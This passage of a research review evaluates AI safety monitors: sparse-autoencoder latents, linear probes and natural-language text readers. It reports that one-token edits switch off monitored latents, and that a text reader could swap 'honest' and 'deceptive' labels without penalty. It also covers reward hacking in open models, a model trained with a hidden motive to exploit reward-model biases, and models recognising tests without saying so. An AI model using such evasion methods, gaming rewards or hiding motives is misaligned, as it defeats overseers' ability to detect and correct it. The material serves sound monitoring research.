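The difference between 82–95% and 23–34% comes from how the researchers chose the latents. They suspect that many of the strongest latents are active on almost any text, which makes them hard to switch off. Such latents would also be useless to a monitor, because they are active on harmful and harmless requests alike. The weakest latents are probably "dead", meaning no input activates them.

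The targeted switch-off tests most closely resemble monitoring. When the original is a harmful instruction and the unrelated text is a harmless prompt, the tested latents are active on the harmful text and inactive on the harmless one. Someone building a monitor would choose latents in much the same way, so the high figure is more relevant, even though the low one describes stronger latents.

A latent that happens to separate two sentences might have no clear meaning, and a monitor's designer would want latents with reliable labels. The researchers also tested two latents whose labels fitted their activity well, taken from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents. For each latent, they found one-token edits that switched it off in a sentence that had activated it strongly. This shows that a good label doesn't guarantee stability, but two latents are too few to estimate how often such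 edits exist.

### Two controls

If a deliberate search produces a large change in the reading, the search may have found something unusual, or the reading may shift whenever anyone changes a word. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write 50 variants of each text. Each variant replaced one word with a synonym, without any search for synonyms that would disturb the reading.

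The synonym swaps left an average overlap of 66% to 73%, depending on the model and SAE. For both Gemma models, overlap was about 3 percentage points lower with the SAE that had more latents. If the original text activates 40 latents, an ordinary synonym leaves 26 to 29 of them active, and the automated search leaves 8 to 12. Ordinary instability therefore accounts for roughly 30 percentage points of the loss, and the search adds another 40 to 50.

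None of the synonym swaps switched any of the selected single latents. This is reassuring for a monitor that watches the strongest latents, but the researchers ran this control only in the untargeted setting, on the most and least active latents. The 0% should therefore be compared with the 23–34% that the search achieved on the strongest latents in the first version. Nobody ran the control on the latents that separate one text from another, around 90% of which the search could switch off, so it is unknown how often a synonym would switch those off.

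The synonym figures also help in judging attackers who can't see inside the model they want to fool. In the first version, the researchers took single-token replacements found on one model and tried them on the other. The overlap was about 56% in one direction and 59% in the other, compared with 15–20% on the model where the replacements were found. The synonym and transfer figures come from different experiments, but a borrowed edit seems to reduce overlap only somewhat more than a random synonym does.

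The other control concerns the model itself. If the edit confused the model about the text, a changed reading would be correct, and the SAE would not be at fault. The researchers trained a linear probe for each dataset and model to detect one property from the activations: whether a prompt was harmful, a headline was about business, a review was positive, or a sentence was about art or the humanities. Each probe classified at least 90% of the original test texts correctly. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts and recorded how much its miss rate rose:

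| Model | Harmful prompt | Business news | Positive review | Art or humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.3 | +1.8 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 |

The largest increase, 4.5 percentage points, is about 27 extra misses among 600 texts. For harmful prompts, which matter most here, the increase was between 0 and 2.3 points. Results were worst for review sentences in every model, perhaps because their tone can depend on a single adjective. If the edit replaced that adjective, the sentence may no longer have been positive, in which case the probe's new reading was correct.

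The same altered texts therefore changed most of the top latents but barely affected the probes, so a simple classifier could still identify the topic from the activations. This is strong evidence that the SAE readings are more fragile than the model's own representation of the topic. The activations as a whole may still have changed considerably, since each probe measures only one broad property and could miss other changes.

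In the first version, the researchers instead had the models complete the prompt about the previous sentence before and after the edit, then asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two summaries had the same main topic. GPT-4.1-mini judged that they did in 93 to 100% of cases, and it agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 examples. But two texts can share a topic and still be requests for very different things, such as how people commit fraud and how people report it.

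### Does one token leave the meaning alone?

The whole procedure rests on using edit distance as a stand-in for distance in meaning. Li and colleagues state this as a formal assumption. If *d* is the edit distance between two texts and *m* is the difference in their meaning, then

*L*₁ · *d* ≤ *m* ≤ *L*₂ · *d*

for two positive constants *L*₁ and *L*₂. In words, each edit changes the meaning by at least a little and at most a fixed amount. They justify this by observing that small changes to a text typically shift its meaning only slightly.

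A single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning or barely change it. Inserting "not" into "The drug is safe" does the first, and replacing "big" with "large" does the second. To cover both cases, *L*₁ must be almost zero and *L*₂ must be large, so the assumption allows a one-token edit to have nearly any effect. A paraphrase that changes every word but keeps the meaning fits the assumption even less well.

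This matters because the search favours whatever moves the reading most, and changing the meaning can move it. One token is also a fifth of a five-token headline. Part of the measured effect could therefore be the SAE responding correctly to a change in meaning.

The results suggest that this is not the main explanation. If it were, longer texts should be more stable, because one token makes up less of them. In the first version, they were slightly less stable. Replacing one token left an overlap of 15–20% in sentences of about 20 to 25 tokens, and 22–26% in the much shorter headlines. The probes also continued to detect the original topics. But two datasets are weak evidence for a claim about length, and a probe for "business news" wouldn't detect an edit that turned a rise in profits into a fall.

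Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared different kinds of edit directly. Balogh used 50 sentence pairs for each kind and measured the length of the change in the SAE's reading as a fraction of the length of the original reading:

*D* = ‖*z*′ − *z*‖ / ‖*z*‖

A value of 0.1 means that the reading moved by a tenth of its own length. Unlike concept overlap, this measure takes account of how strongly each latent responds. The averages for four kinds of edit on three models were:

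| Edit | Example | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added "not" | is safe → is not safe | 0.073 | 0.342 | 0.379 |
| Typing error | hospital → hopsital | 0.067 | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Synonym | big → large | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.199 |
| Changed number | 3 doses → 8 doses | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.111 |

Adding "not" moved the readings most, as it should, but the other changes did not rank as they would if the reading tracked meaning. On all three models, a harmless misspelling such as "hopsital" moved the reading more than twice as far as a changed number, even though giving 8 doses instead of 3 could harm a patient.

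Balogh also took pairs of sentences from real chest X-ray reports that differed only in "left" and "right". In the 20% of pairs where Qwen's reading moved least, it moved by an average of about 0.3% of its length. This is the failure in which a different meaning gets nearly the same reading, and it arose without any search for inputs that would cause it.

The reading can retain information even when it moves only a little. A probe could recover the number of doses perfectly from the SAE's latents, because the digit appears in the text and leaves a clear trace. Negation gave the opposite result on Qwen, moving the reading a long way on average even though some of the information was missing.

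Balogh measured how well a probe detects negation by the chance that it ranks a random negated sentence above a random affirmative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On sentence patterns not seen in training, a probe on the activations scored 1.00, while a probe on the SAE's latents scored 0.85. Balogh recovered part of the loss by training the SAE differently. So how far a reading moves is a poor guide to whether a monitor could still detect what it needs to. The SAEs were small, with 4,096 latents each, and larger ones might do better.

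Concept overlap has a similar problem. When Bolik and colleagues added one to five adjectives to a noun, typically between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun alone were no longer active on it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active and some for "yellow" to become active too.

They also checked whether words that people consider typical of a category share more latents with the category's name, for example whether "robin" shares more with "bird" than "penguin" does. For most categories, typicality and overlap were almost unrelated, so an overlap of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of the meaning has been lost.

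Part of the reason is that latents are counted as either on or off, so a slight shift can count as a complete loss. Bolik and colleagues traced some of the lost latents back to earlier layers, where they had been active. At the point of loss, about 80% of these were close to zero on the noun, just below the level needed to count as active, and few were strongly negative.

Ordinary paraphrases can have the same effect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) includes examples in which a latent ranked 128th on a sentence and between 134th and 205th on a paraphrase of it. In an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active, a drop of six places can be enough to deactivate a latent.

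### Changing one attribute on purpose

A monitor could pass every stability test by never responding to anything. In the synonym control, the weakest latents stayed inactive in every case, and many of them are probably dead. Evaluators therefore also need to change the input in a way that should affect the reading and check that the right latent responds.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They took photographs of birds and everyday scenes that people had already labelled and looked for the latents that best matched each label. Their standard setting allowed up to three latents per label, because a concept can be spread over several latents.

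They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. In the bird pictures, for example, a plain breast became spotted while the bird's pose and the background stayed the same. In the scenes, the generator removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. After an automatic check and human review, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

For each pair, the researchers check whether any of the latents matched to the new attribute is active before and after the edit. They count +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes, and they average this over all pairs to get Δ_added. They do the same for the attribute that the edit removed, which gives Δ_removed. The score is the difference:

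score = Δ_added − Δ_removed

In a hypothetical set of 100 image pairs, each edit changes a solid belly to a striped one. The "striped" latents are active on 10 of the original pictures and 70 of the edited ones, so Δ_added is 0.6. The "solid" latents are active on 80 originals and 30 edited pictures, so Δ_removed is −0.5. The score is Δ_added − Δ_removed, which is 1.1 out of a possible 2. It would be 0 if the edits didn't change how often the latents were active. For the scenes, the highest possible score is 1 because the generator only removes objects.

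Untrained SAEs with random weights scored close to zero, as they should. An existing measure of how consistently each latent stands for one concept gave trained and untrained SAEs similar scores, so a good score on it would mean little.

The match with human labels was a poor guide to the response to the edits. For one common type of SAE, on the bird pictures, the match kept improving as the researchers increased the number of latents to 2,048, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller number and then dropped sharply.

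A latent can match a label because it tracks something that usually appears alongside the labelled thing. One latent that matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis pictures, one of which contained no visible ball. Similarly, a latent labelled "fraud" might respond to banking vocabulary instead of fraud itself. It would look accurate on examples where all the fraud involves banks, but miss fraud elsewhere.

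The team also counted how often latents changed when their own attribute had stayed the same. This happened in 21% of checks on birds and 12% of checks on scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, and they are low enough to show that the good scores don't come from latents switching at random. But an unwarranted change in one check out of five would be a serious nuisance for a monitor that watches dozens of concepts.

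The image generator may have caused some of those changes. When people re-examined a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check, they rejected about 1 in 10, so some edits probably changed more than intended.

The figures apply to image models and to SAEs with at most 4,096 latents, so they don't indicate how a monitor of a language model would perform. The test design can be applied to language models more easily. An evaluator could take a harmful request, write the closest harmless version, and check that the watched latents switch off. The evaluator could then reword the harmful request without changing what it asks for, and check that the same latents stay on. Balogh's pairs with and without "not" are already close to the first half of this test.

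### From a changed reading to a missed harmful output

Li and colleagues conclude that, without further processing, SAE readings "might be ill-suited for applications in model monitoring and oversight". Their measurements directly support the narrower claim that a one-token change to the input can replace most of the top latents in a reading of what a short text is about. The further claim that someone could use this to hide harmful behaviour from a downstream user is an inference, and several of its steps lack evidence.

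The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long. A working assistant also processes its operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps some long documents. One token among thousands might move the reading much less, but an attacker would have far more places to put it and could change more than one. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

The main results also rely on a reading at a single position, after a prompt that directed the model to the topic. Some monitors take a reading at every token of the request and the reply, and an edit that suppresses a latent at one position may leave it active at others. The two latents from Neuronpedia offer limited evidence on this point. For these, the researchers took the reading at the word that had activated the latent most strongly, and an edit elsewhere in the sentence could still switch the latent off.

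The largest gap is still that the researchers did not check how the models would answer the altered requests. Only one of the four datasets contained harmful requests, and nobody tested a complete monitor with a rule and a threshold. It is therefore unknown how many alerts would have been lost and how many harmful answers would have gone out without an alert.

These numbers could differ widely. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 200 requests and a monitor flags all of them. After a small edit to each request, 120 of the alerts disappear, but in 90 of those cases the edit also led the model to refuse or misunderstand the request. That leaves 30 harmful answers without an alert, so the rate of concealment is 15%. An evaluator who looked only at the monitor would report that the edits defeated it 60% of the time.

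Many of the tokens the search found also look out of place in an English sentence, and a person reading the log might well notice them. The researchers limited how many tokens could change but did not require the result to read naturally. A search restricted to natural wording would have fewer options. The synonym control gives only a lower limit on how far such a search could move the reading, since the synonyms were not chosen for their effect.

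The probes' good performance also needs careful interpretation. The search selected each edit for its effect on the SAE's latents, without using the probes' scores. The results therefore show only that edits aimed at an SAE seldom disturb a probe for a broad topic. If the probe were the main monitor, an attacker who knew about it would search for edits that lower its score, and Li and colleagues did not run that search.

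## Choosing what the monitor reads

Probes were robust to the edits that disturbed SAE readings, though only on short texts and broad topics. The choice of reading for a working monitor also depends on what it takes to build, whether it uses little enough compute to run on every conversation, and which harmful cases it tends to miss.

| | Probe | SAE latents | Text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Labelled examples of one property | Many unlabelled activations, then a label for each latent | Two copies of the model, trained together |
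| Cost per activation | Tiny | Small | About 500 tokens of generated text |
| Can report | The property chosen in advance | Any concept that has a latent | Anything it can put into words |
| Typical miss | Inputs unlike the training examples | A concept with no latent, or a latent just below its threshold | A true detail that the text omits or replaces with an invented one |
| Test that exposes the miss | Miss rate for each type of input | Edits that change one concept | Picking the true account from false ones |

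Training a probe takes examples of what it should detect. A bank that wants alerts for password requests can collect these, but a developer whose new model behaves strangely may have none, because nobody yet knows what to look for.

### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, January 2026) tested cyberattack probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are a constant problem because an attacker's question about a software flaw can look almost the same as one from the person who has to fix it.

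The probe has to combine the activations of all the tokens in a prompt into one score. The simplest design takes an average:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*h*ⱼ

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens. Averaging works for short prompts, but in a long prompt the harmless text outweighs the harmful part. Suppose a user pastes in 900,000 tokens of code, about the length of the team's long test prompts, and adds a 20-token harmful request. If each token of the request scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the average is about −0.9999, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

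Keeping only the highest score, which is 5 in this example, would fix this, but it would give a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm than a short one. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, about 59% of harmless prompts of this length would trigger an alert.

The team selected a compromise. Its probe averages the scores within every stretch of 10 tokens, gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and keeps the highest of these averages. The following figures compare it with simpler designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to read the text and judge it:

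| Monitor | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks over several turns | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average of the whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Averages of 10 tokens (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
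| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

None of these probes was trained on long prompts. The first two missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, but would have looked like usable monitors if tested only on short ones. The team also trained a weighted-average probe on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of the attacks in long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much, and it missed 29% of the attacks spread over several turns.

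Those attacks begin as harmless conversations and gradually become malicious. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, even though its training data included such conversations. The design that keeps the highest-scoring tokens missed far fewer but flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security. No design did best on every type of input, and the team concludes that shifts in the type of input remain difficult for probes and for language models used as monitors.

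The main argument for probes is cost. The team combined all the error rates into one figure, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. By that measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. However, the team reports that its improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

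Anyone who receives alerts from such a probe should therefore ask for its miss rate on each type of input the service handles. The combined figure would not show how often the probe misses on the whole case files that a law firm pastes into its assistant, or on helpdesk conversations that run to 30 turns.

### A probe may respond to the wrong thing

A low miss rate can mislead if the test cases let a detector succeed for the wrong reason. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors that check whether conduct breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The detectors included the researchers' own probe and several guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

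In one example, the rule requires data to be deleted within 90 days, and a company has kept it for 400. A guard model correctly flags the violation, but it also flags the same case after the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Across all the guards and probes they tested, deleting, shuffling or swapping the rules left accuracy unchanged. The researchers call this rule blindness.

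Some of the guards never receive the rule, so they could not have responded to it. Latent Policy Guard is more informative because it does receive the rule. It cited the position of the correct clause 91 to 95% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. An auditor who saw the correct clause cited beside a verdict would naturally assume that the clause had affected it.

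The problem was hard to see on existing benchmarks. Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple model that counts words and never sees the rule could solve four of the seven public benchmarks in their main comparison. To rule out this shortcut, they built a test that crosses two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for five years. A company that has held its records for 400 days breaks only the first rule, and a company that deleted them after 30 days breaks only the second. A detector that ignores the rule must give each company the same verdict under both rules, so it is right in exactly two of the four cases. The fast detectors failed this kind of test, but a model that reasoned step by step could pass it.

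Their own probe detected more than word counts. The researchers calibrated it on other kinds of data and then tested it on regulatory cases. It ranked a compliant case above a violation 78% of the time, against 52% for the word counter and 50% for guessing. But the two tied at 73% when averaged over 11 datasets, each held out in turn. The probe seems to detect a general sign of wrongdoing, which could help find cases to review but gives little information about compliance with a particular rule. Most of these results come from a model with 1 billion parameters, and larger models may represent the link between rule and conduct more clearly.

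Rule blindness matters most when the rules change. If a hospital shortens its retention limit from two years to 90 days, a record held for 400 days becomes a violation. A rule-blind monitor that passed the record before the change will pass it again, so the compliance officer will see no alert.

Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, announced in September 2026, raise a similar question about what a probe detects. Goodfire reports that three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) hacked their rewards in 50 to 96% of runs on three common agent benchmarks. To build the probes, it computed the difference between the models' average activations on simple synthetic code examples with and without cheating, and used the direction of that difference as the signal. It also reports that the probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they work well beyond the data used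 to train them.

To check what the signal meant, the company searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These passages suggest that the signal responds to the idea of gaming a measure, not just to features of computer code. They don't establish that the signal distinguishes a model that is cheating from one that is only reading or reasoning about cheating. The high rates of reward hacking also make some statistics uninformative. When 96% of runs involve a hack, a probe that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time, so a buyer needs to know how often the probe flags honest runs.

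### Numerical noise and changing verdicts

A model can compute slightly different activations when it processes the same text twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether this noise alone changes a probe's classification.

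Khatri trained 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly to classify the sentiment of film reviews or to detect spam. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed at one batch size (the number of requests processed together) and one numerical precision, then ran it on activations computed in other ways and compared its classifications example by example.

When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about 1 in 1,300. At the highest precision, with only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 comparisons produced a different verdict. Rounding is therefore a negligible source of misses for a probe that reads users' requests.

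Probes that read the model's reply gave less consistent results. In a common low-precision format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token (a word or word fragment) for 2.1% of inputs and the twentieth for 25%. The probes' verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the replies had diverged and in only 0.12 to 0.15% where they matched. Most of the changed verdicts therefore came from differences in the model's replies, not from instability in the probes.

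Overall accuracy did not reflect many of these changes. If rerunning 1,000 conversations adds ten alerts and removes ten others, the number of alerts stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's measurements, accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, so Khatri recommends reporting agreement on individual examples.

Because a rerun may produce a different reply, an auditor who reruns a disputed conversation may not reproduce the alert or its absence. The operator should therefore save the original reply and score. Khatri's tasks were simple, and the replies were only 20 tokens long. Replies of several thousand tokens could diverge at many more points.

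### What SAE latents add

An SAE can detect concepts for which nobody has collected examples, and it takes little more compute to run than a probe. Both properties help an operator whose list of threats keeps changing, although single-word edits can disturb the readings.

The labels are a weak point because a latent may track something that merely accompanies the labelled concept. The usual test of a label doesn't catch this, because it checks only how well the label predicts when the latent is active (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

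Missing concepts are harder to notice than bad labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

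The team gave AI agents various tools and asked them to find out why the model behaved oddly. An SAE trained on general text had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. This SAE did not reliably help the agents find the cause. In earlier work that the team describes, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained partly on the invented documents. An auditor who suspects a hidden motive will rarely have the training data that produced it, and a rule cannot flag the motive if the SAE has no latent for it.

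### Why a good reconstruction can hide a false description

Text readers should suit this problem better, because they can describe a concept without having a dedicated unit for it. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that their users judge them mainly by how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description.

A description can help to rebuild an activation without being true, just as guests at a party may all know whom you mean by "the man drinking champagne" even if his glass contains sparkling water. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it correctly, and argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation.

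Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns the point into a proof. A vocabulary of two words is enough to follow it. Suppose a model has only two possible activations, (1, 0) when it reports its work honestly and (0, 1) when it hides an error. The verbalizer can write only "honest" or "deceptive", and the reconstructor turns the word back into an activation. Now compare two such pairs of networks:

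| Activation | What the model is doing | Word from pair A | Rebuilt by A | Word from pair B | Rebuilt by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Reporting honestly | honest | (1, 0) | deceptive | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Hiding an error | deceptive | (0, 1) | honest | (0, 1) |

In pair B, the verbalizer swaps the two words and the reconstructor swaps them back. Both pairs rebuild every activation perfectly, so both get the highest possible score. But a person who reads the words as ordinary English would be misled every time by pair B and never by pair A. A monitor that raises an alert on "deceptive" would flag the honest reports from pair B and miss every hidden error.

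The same thing works with any number of words or sentences. Let AV be the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and σ any consistent swap of texts. The new verbalizer applies σ after AV, and the new reconstructor reverses σ before applying AR. The two swaps cancel:

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

Any score that depends only on the round trip from activation to text and back is therefore unchanged. But what the monitor learns from the text depends on whether it understands the words the same way the encoder and decoder do. The score doesn't measure this, so even a very high reconstruction score can't guarantee that the monitor gets a true account.

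The proof shows that behaviour like pair B's is possible, but trained text readers may seldom behave that way, because their training keeps them close to ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a secret code that depends on exact wording. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, because these changes would preserve the meaning of false claims too.

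An experiment that Denamganaï discusses shows that in trained networks, too, reconstruction scores can fail to reflect whether descriptions are true. Researchers started one text reader from implausible descriptions and another from ordinary ones. After training, the two had nearly equal reconstruction scores, 0.68 and 0.70, but an AI judge rated 7.6% of the ordinary reader's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other reader's.

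### Picking the true account

The reconstruction score cannot show whether a monitor learns the truth from the text, so Denamganaï tested this directly. The tests used publicly released text readers for Qwen2.5-7B, on 96 real conversations, and Gemma-3-12B, on 93.

For each conversation, a separate language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. If the true account mentioned a question about trademarks, a false version might mention copyright instead. An AI judge read the text reader's description of one activation, taken near the end of the conversation, and chose the account that best matched the description.

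Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so a raw success rate would flatter the judge. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description from a different conversation and measured how much the correct description helped:

gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

The score is the share of false accounts that the monitor ranks below the true one. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with a description from another conversation. The gain is this increase of 0.052 divided by the 0.437 needed to reach a perfect ranking, or 12%.

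An easier version replaced the altered accounts with true accounts of other conversations, so the monitor only had to identify which conversation the description came from. With one exception, monitors that used Qwen's descriptions or activations had gains of 58 to 74%. The descriptions therefore contained considerable information about the general subject.

When the rivals differed from the truth in only one or two claims, the AI judge gained 12% with Qwen's descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's, compared with 92 to 100% when it read the transcript. A supervisor reading the descriptions would often learn what a conversation was about but not what happened in it. That may be enough to choose conversations for review, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an assistant gave advice or refused to give it.

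Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. The transcript contains the whole conversation, while the description comes from a single activation. Denamganaï also kept only rival accounts that another AI judge had rejected after reading the transcript, which made a high score for the transcript more likely. A probe on the same activation also did poorly, gaining 17% when given the true account in its original words and 5%, not distinguishable from zero, when given a paraphrase. Some details may never have reached that activation in an easily extractable form, so their absence from the description may not be a fault in the text reader.

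Either way, when the answer to a question is in the transcript, a monitor should read the transcript. A text reader is worth using only if it reports information that isn't in the transcript.

### When a score carries more than a description

Denamganaï's second experiment tested such a case. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, and some prompts contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. The monitor's task was to determine whether the hint had caused the answer.

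In one example, the model answers B without a hint and D when the professor suggests D, so the hint caused the change. In the comparison case, the professor suggests B and the model answers B, as it would have without the hint. The two transcripts look alike because in both the model gives the answer the professor suggested. Only the run without a hint distinguishes them, and no monitor received that run.

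The activations contained information about whether a hint had mattered. A linear probe ranked a case in which the hint had mattered above one in which it had not 72 to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87% of the time for Gemma. However, none of the text readers' 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. No monitor that read these descriptions gained more than 8%.

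This comparison favours the probe. It was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, and Denamganaï read the activation at the position where the probe worked best for Qwen. The text readers had no instructions about what to look for, and their output might have mentioned the hint if they had been applied to the activation at another position. But an operator setting up an alert usually knows what to look for and can train a probe for it.

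A readable report may therefore carry less information than a bare score. A score of 0.8 for "the hint caused this answer" addresses the one fact that the monitor needed, which the fluent paragraph in this experiment left out. Fluency is also a risk because a reader who sees a sensible description of the question has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator could treat the absence of a worrying explanation as exoneration.

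Further training may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave text readers activations from several layers and earlier positions, and rewarded them for true claims during a short final phase of training. The improved readers made fewer false claims and did better on most tests, but they did not get better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

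Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's probe results suggest otherwise, at least for a similar task on different models. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training could make descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improved. Scores for identifying the historical period of a text and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer rose early in training and then fell. A developer who stopped training at the highest reconstruction score could therefore end up with a worse tool for auditors.

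### The case for text readers in audits

The best argument for text readers comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. For example, the model unexpectedly replied in Russian, and nobody would have trained a probe for "the model believes this user's first language is Russian" before reading the text reader's descriptions.

In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. From the transcript alone, this could have been deliberate deception or a mistake. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, which the team interpreted as the model registering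 the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate method that traces how internal features influence an answer also supported the explanation that the model had computed the result in advance.

The audit also looked for signs that the model represented its situation as a test. The team read 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description contained such a sign. The team flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

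This measurement also shows that a text reader can easily miss things. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned its suspicion in writing more often than the descriptions revealed it. Fifty positions are a small part of a reply of several thousand tokens, but even descriptions from tokens right beside the written suspicion failed to mention it.

Reading every position is seldom practical. Describing one activation takes about 500 generated tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description could cover a longer passage. When a model had invented a result after a tool failed, signs of this appeared throughout the passage, so moderate averaging made them easier to find. But averaging diluted the signs of a word the model was keeping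 secret, which appeared mostly at the start of its reply, much as long prompts diluted the scores of the simplest Gemini probe.

Text readers also helped agents investigate the model with the hidden motive. Some agents that had a text reader but no access to the training data found the cause of the model's odd habits, typically after a description linked an odd answer to "known reward model biases". The text readers did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, but they helped the agents connect those habits to a common cause. Anthropic developed this method and tested it on its own models, so independent audits would strengthen the evidence.

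Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means. After an alert, the team could check with a probe. If descriptions from a few dozen transcripts suggest that a model disguises failed tool calls, the team can rig more tools to fail, label the replies as honest or disguised, and train a probe on them. The probe takes little enough compute to run on every reply. The team can also estimate its miss rate, which the descriptions alone could not provide, using labelled examples held back from training.

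## Testing for bias in decisions as well as in explanations

Bias in a hiring screen usually shows only across many decisions, whereas a disguised tool call can be seen in a single case. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made matched versions of 2,484 public résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnic group. Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that averaged $899 more for the male versions. The difference could go either way on a single résumé, so a woman who saw only her own estimate could not have detected the pattern.

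An explanation of a decision is hard to judge for bias alone, because the person who receives it has no other to compare it with. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models a fixed decision to explain and changed only the demographic details of the person concerned. The paired explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. That figure counts differences in both directions, so it doesn't show that one group regularly gets the shorter explanation.

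To find evidence about how a system treats different groups, someone has to pool its decisions. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

### Two tests on an invented hiring screen

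Suppose a company runs a screening model on 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women. The model passes 150 men and 110 women on to an interview. The simplest test compares the two pass rates:

gap = 150/500 − 110/500 = 30% − 22% = 8 percentage points

The formal name for a gap of zero is statistical parity (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Regulators often divide the lower rate by the higher one instead, which gives the disparate impact ratio, here 22/30 = 0.73. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.8 as a common threshold, so this screen would fail.

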